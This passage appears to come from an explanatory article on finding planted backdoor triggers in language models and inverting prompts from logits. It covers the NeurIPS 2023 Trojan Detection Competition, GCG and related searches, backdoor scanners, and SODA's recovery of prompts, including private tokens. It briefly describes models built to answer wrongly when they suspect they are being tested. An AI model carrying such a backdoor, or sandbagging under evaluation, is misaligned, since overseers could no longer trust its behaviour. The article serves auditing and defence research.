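The organizers ranked entries by the average of two scores, both based on BLEU, the measure of overlap between two texts. The first was the forcing score, officially the reverse-engineered attack success rate. It compares the model's greedy output after each predicted trigger with the target. The second was recall, which compares the predicted triggers with the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers Y and predicted triggers X,

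recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every y in Y and the maximum is over every x in X. Each planted trigger thus counts according to the prediction most similar to it. An entrant who found two of the ten triggers exactly, with no overlap between the predictions and the other eight, would have a recall of 0.2.

In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues used the smaller model to compare several methods, including the universal trigger method of Wallace and colleagues.

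| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Most entrants reached forcing scores close to 1, some without gradients, but no entrant's recall exceeded 0.17. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because unrelated sentences share some short word sequences by chance. At this level, recall was also only weakly related to whether the prompts worked, since the universal triggers had the second-highest recall in the table and the lowest forcing score.

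The forcing scores are a poor guide to which algorithm is best, because GCG appears both near the bottom and at the top. The organizers had trained the model to resist PEZ and GCG. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won the track for the smaller model. They report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force a target from 120 to 17 seconds on one A100 graphics card. They also changed the loss and the starting prompts.

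### Why stronger searches missed the planted triggers

A search that minimizes the target loss finds the planted trigger only if it doesn't encounter a prompt with a lower loss. To test this, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from known planted triggers. GCG stayed at about 33 per cent of them in the model used for the final ranking, but at only 5.5 per cent in an earlier model from the contest's development phase. Running GCG for fifty steps from a planted trigger lowered the target loss by about 30 per cent in the final model and 70 per cent in the earlier one.

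For two thirds of the triggers in the final model, a search that reached the planted trigger would therefore have left it for a prompt with a lower loss. A more powerful optimizer would not solve this problem and might make it worse. Even when GCG did not leave a planted trigger, other prompts may have a lower loss. There are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so if only one in 10^30 produced a given target, 10^17 prompts would still do so, while each target had only ten planted triggers.

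Entrants tried other objectives, but none distinguished the planted triggers from other prompts. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes Anshuman Suri's attempt. He noticed that the known pairs of triggers and targets had very low perplexity, so he kept searching after each success and submitted the 20 prompts with the lowest perplexity. His recall rose from about 0.13 to 0.16, which is still within the range for random sentences.

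Known triggers made it easier to find prompts that forced other targets, though these prompts were not the planted triggers. When Straznickas and colleagues started a search from a trigger planted for an unrelated target, they sometimes needed only one to three steps. Suri noticed that prompts tried while searching for one target often produced other planted targets. Starting from known triggers raised his combined score from around 20 to around 30 per cent, and reusing each new prompt as a starting point raised it further. The fine-tuning may have left the triggers connected, but nobody established how.

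An auditor outside a contest would usually know less than the entrants did, because someone who secretly plants a backdoor does not publish the list of targets, a sample of triggers or the original weights. Straznickas and colleagues add that recovering a trigger could be impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions, though they expect detecting tampering with a model to be much easier.

### Searches for triggers since 2025

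Later work has had more success with short triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) builds a trigger one token at a time. It scores every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best few, extends them by another token and repeats. To avoid prompts that work for ordinary reasons, it excludes some tokens and penalizes others that the model already associates with the target. If the maximum length is too short, the search may find only part of the trigger, which can still be enough to show that a trigger exists. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a similar search that tries the tokens in every order and stops when another token brings little improvement.

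*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares the CSO method with a search based only on likelihood, using Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Both methods always recovered the one-token trigger "seriously". For "Tell me seriously", CSO succeeded in 212 of 240 runs and the likelihood search in 87. For a two-token trigger based on the word "Briefly", CSO succeeded in 65 of 80 runs and the likelihood search in none. The search objective clearly matters, but triggers of up to three tokens also have far fewer competing candidates than the contest's triggers, which had at least five tokens.

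Other methods change how the search finds or scores candidates. *Patronus* (2025) combines HotFlip's gradient estimate with a loss based on the model's internal representations instead of its output. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) has a language model propose triggers and revise them in response to the loss. In the one example the paper describes in detail, this process reconstructed the planted trigger "cf".

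*ContextBench* (2025) ran into the same problem as the contest. It used EPO, a gradient-guided search that also favours fluent text, on models with several kinds of planted behaviour. Some of these models gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested they were being tested. EPO often found prompts that produced wrong answers but didn't contain this trigger. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, to recognize the trigger, and had EPO optimize the probe's response instead of the model's output. This worked much better, but training the probe required examples of the trigger.

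Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any prompt that implies the year is 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce a known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. They identified the trigger in models with toy backdoors but not in more realistic cases.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also set off the planted behaviour, so a trigger that looks intended may not be the planted one. An auditor may not need the exact wording to remove the behaviour, but does need it to trace the behaviour's source.

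Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a backdoor scanner that doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger or the target. Models tend to memorize the examples that planted a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to output memorized text. It then looks for recurring pieces and tests whether they change the model's output and attention in ways typical of a trigger.

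AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. Finding a working trigger is a weaker result than recovering the planted one. The scanner is mainly suited to triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

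### Using logits to identify a prompt

The contest's entrants had only the text of each target. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies what an investigator could recover if they also had the model's logits for the text. It assumes that the investigator has the model's weights and knows the length of the original prompt.

Output text alone can fail to identify a prompt, even in a very small model. TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, produces "You should be ashamed of yourself" after both the question "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" and a short string of garbled word fragments. However, when two prompts lead to the same word, the model usually assigns that word a different probability after each prompt, and its scores for all the other words also differ.

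Skapars and colleagues therefore use two different losses. Let x be the original prompt, x′ a candidate and y₁, …, yₘ the output. The loss for text is

Φ_text = Σᵢ [maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)].

Each term is the gap between the most probable token and the output token. The sum is 0 when every output token ranks first, so every prompt that achieves an exact match is a perfect solution. The loss for logits is

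Φ_logit = Σᵢ d(rᵢ(x′), rᵢ(x)),

where rᵢ is the vector of logits for output token i and d is a measure of distance. This sum is 0 only if the candidate reproduces the recorded logits.

Logits can identify a short prompt because they can carry more information than is needed to specify it. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, specifying a ten-token prompt takes about 156 bits, but one output token can convey at most 15.6. TinyStories-33M calculates its logits from a vector of 768 numbers, which could convey 7,680 bits at only 10 bits per number. Two short prompts are therefore unlikely to produce the same logits, though this doesn't prove that every prompt's logits are unique.

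### How SODA works

The search method is called SODA (sparse one-hot discrete Adam). Like GBDA, it gives each prompt position a score for every token in the vocabulary. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set all scores to 0.
2. Convert the scores at each position into weights with a softmax, and give the model the weighted average of the token embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and update them with a modified version of Adam, a common form of gradient descent.
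4. Multiply every score by a number slightly below 1, a step called decay.
5. Take the token with the highest score at each position and run the model on this real prompt. Stop if the loss is close enough to 0.
6. Clear Adam's memory at regular intervals. At longer intervals, also replace the scores with small random numbers.

SODA adds no random noise to the weights, unlike GBDA. It also uses a low softmax temperature, typically 0.05, which pushes the mixtures towards single tokens. A token that leads all 50,256 others by 0.5 gets about 30 per cent of the weight, and one that leads by 1 gets more than 99.9 per cent.

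Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each score by γ·m/√v, where γ is the step size. Both averages start at 0 and are too small at first, so the standard version corrects them. SODA leaves out this correction, which makes its steps larger after each reset because v stays too small for longer than m does.

The effect is large with the settings for Pythia-1.4B, where m keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.5 per cent. If the gradient stays constant, the first step after a reset is 1.4 times the usual size. The steps grow to about three times the usual size by the thirteenth and are still 1.8 times as large at the 75th, when the next reset comes. Decay counteracts this. At a factor of 0.98 per step, a score that the gradient no longer reinforces halves in 34 steps, so an early mistake soon loses its lead.

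Skapars and colleagues removed these parts to see what each contributed. The table shows exact recovery rates, as percentages, using the full logits of one output token.

| Version | Exact recovery |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5 |
| With Adam's usual correction | 45.5 |
| Without resets | 44.2 |
| Without decay | 20.0 |
| Token weights only, without the other three parts | 23.4 |
| Free embeddings with standard Adam | 24.6 |

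Representing the prompt by token weights did about as well on its own as optimizing free embeddings. The gain came from combining it with the three changes to the optimizer. These changes depend on each other, since leaving out only decay gave a worse result than leaving out all three.

### Recovering random prompts

The main test used 10,000 prompts of random tokens on TinyStories-33M, with 1,000 of each length from one to ten tokens. SODA ran for up to 100,000 steps, as did PEZ, which rounds its vectors to real tokens at every step. The test also included PIA (prompt inversion attack), which adjusts free embeddings for up to 50,000 steps with a penalty for distance from real tokens, then goes through the positions once from left to right and tests nearby tokens at each.

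To give GCG and ARCA a similar running time to SODA, Skapars and colleagues allowed them 700 updates with 700 candidates each, or about 490,000 forward passes. Each SODA step includes a forward pass, a backward pass and a check of the real prompt, which together equal about four forward passes. SODA's 100,000 steps therefore equal about 400,000 forward passes, so the amount of computation was similar too. All the experiments in the paper took 5,400 GPU-hours in total.

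The table gives exact recovery in per cent.

| Method | Full logits of one output token | Text of 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5 | 3.6 |
| PIA | 19.7 | 0 |
| PEZ | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| ARCA | 10.1 | 1.6 |

A tenth of the prompts have only one token, so a method that recovered all of these and no others would score 10 per cent. With logits, PIA's final pass tests practically the whole vocabulary at each position, so it should find all the one-token prompts. Trying every token would take about 50,000 forward passes, a tenth of GCG's budget. GCG's and ARCA's results are therefore very weak for methods with access to the full logits.

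GCG's settings may have hurt its results. This version never restarted and used a large batch of 700 candidates per step. Versions of GCG with smaller batches did better in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, which ranked methods by target loss. That benchmark also placed GCG far above PEZ, but here PEZ was slightly better when the logits were available, so a search that is good at forcing a text can evidently be bad at matching a vector of logits.

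Skapars and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict prompts directly from logits, and it recovered 3.9 per cent of them. Such a model doesn't need access to the weights of the model under investigation, but it must be trained on many examples.

### Longer prompts and larger vocabularies

SODA found every two-token prompt within 1,000 steps, although there are 2.5 billion possibilities. Longer prompts can take thousands of steps before any progress is visible. Tokens in the middle were harder to recover than the first and last ones. The last token probably has the most direct influence on the logits, but the researchers had no explanation for why the first was also easier to recover.

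The next table shows exact recovery from logits on five models, in per cent.

| Model | Vocabulary | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 151,936 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 42.4 |

On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered almost every prompt of up to five tokens. Its overall rate was 79.5 per cent, so its average for prompts of six to ten tokens must have been only about 59 per cent.

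Skapars and colleagues consider vocabulary size a better predictor of difficulty than the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL has three times as many parameters as the smaller Qwen model but was much easier. Qwen's larger vocabulary allows about 250 times as many five-token prompts as GPT-2's. But the two families also differ in design, and vocabulary size cannot be the whole explanation because the two Qwen models have the same vocabulary and very different results at five tokens.

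Natural prompts were easier to recover than random ones. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 95.7 per cent of excerpts from children's stories, 87.6 per cent of those from Reddit comments and 79.5 per cent of random prompts. Adding a term that favours ordinary text helps only if the original prompt was something a person would write. It raised the rate for stories to 98.1 per cent but lowered the rate for random prompts to 75.3 per cent.

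### How much of the output is needed

An investigator may have a long text without logits, or the scores of only a few tokens at each step. To compare these cases, Skapars and colleagues ran SODA for 1,000 steps on random prompts of up to three tokens. The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly, with the number of output tokens across the top.

| Logits available per output token | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
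|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Highest one | 1.6 | 26.1 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Highest five | 19.5 | 66.7 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Highest 100 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All | 99.9 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

With 25 output tokens, also using the highest logit for each token almost triples the recovery rate. Extra output tokens help when few logits are available, but they slightly lower the rate when all the logits are, presumably because one token's logits already identify the prompt and the extra terms make the loss harder to minimize in 1,000 steps.

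The researchers also counted false discoveries, prompts that satisfied the loss but were not the original. When SODA had only the text of one output token, 98.2 per cent of the prompts it found were false discoveries. The proportion fell to 48.8 per cent with ten tokens, 15.0 per cent with 25, and zero with 50. When SODA had logits, false discoveries occurred only if it was given just the highest logit of a single token.

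Recovery from text fails for two reasons. With one output token, SODA found a working prompt in about 40 per cent of cases, but it was almost always not the original, so the main obstacle for very short texts is that different prompts can produce the same text. With 25 tokens, most of the prompts it found were the original, but it found none in about 83 per cent of cases, so the main obstacle for longer texts is the search itself. The text loss measures only how far each output token is from first place, whereas full logits give the search a value to match for every token in the vocabulary.

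The second reason does not rule out ambiguity for longer prompts. These prompts had at most three tokens, and each additional token multiplies the number of candidate prompts by the vocabulary size, so identifying a longer prompt would require more text.

Knowing what people are likely to write can make up for some of the missing information. Skapars and colleagues trained a language model to predict the beginnings of children's stories from the 25 tokens that followed. It recovered 29.4 per cent of these beginnings exactly, but only 0.2 per cent of random prompts. Story openings are repetitive, so this result may not carry over to more varied text.

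### Six planted triggers

Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the contest's development phase. They list six of the organizers' planted triggers that SODA recovered exactly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Four consist of five unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external", and two are random strings of letters and digits.

However, SODA used the logits that the model produced after each trigger. Computing those logits requires running the model on the trigger, so an entrant who knew only the targets could not have used this method. The result is relevant to incident investigations, where a log may contain the logits of a harmful output but not the prompt. The six triggers are examples reported without a success rate, so they do not show how often SODA would recover a planted trigger.

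Some interfaces, including OpenAI's Playground and llama.cpp (a program for running open models), display token probabilities, but usually only for the most probable tokens. An outsider would also need the model's weights, because SODA uses gradients.

### Long prompts and failed searches

SODA needs to be given the prompt's length, but an investigator who doesn't know it can try one length after another, at least with full logits. This takes more computation. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA the wrong length for prompts of one to five tokens, it never reported a solution. With short texts and no logits, however, a prompt of the wrong length could also produce the output.

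Length is a more serious limit. SODA did not completely recover any of the test texts of 15 to 25 tokens that contained invented personal details. It found 3.0 per cent of the private tokens, including 9 of 1,040 tokens from passwords and 15 of 1,374 from identity card numbers. GCG found 0.7 per cent. By running 100 searches in parallel from different starting points, the researchers recovered some ordinary sentences of up to 17 tokens, such as "Kitty was so happy, and they both played in the water all day long". The largest model in any of the tests had three billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how difficult recovery would be on a current large model.

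Skapars and colleagues propose using SODA to check accusations against a developer, since someone could publish an offensive text and falsely claim that the developer's model wrote it. If SODA finds a prompt that reproduces the recorded logits, the accusation is very probably true. If it finds none, the strength of the evidence against the accusation depends on how often SODA succeeds under similar conditions.

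Suppose an investigator starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. If SODA succeeds on 99.5 per cent of comparable prompts, a failed search reduces the claim's probability to about 0.5 per cent. At the 42.4 per cent success rate for five random tokens on Qwen2.5-3B, the probability only falls to 37 per cent. A published accusation will often contain text without logits, and at the 3.6 per cent success rate for 25 tokens of text, a failed search only reduces the probability to 49 per cent.
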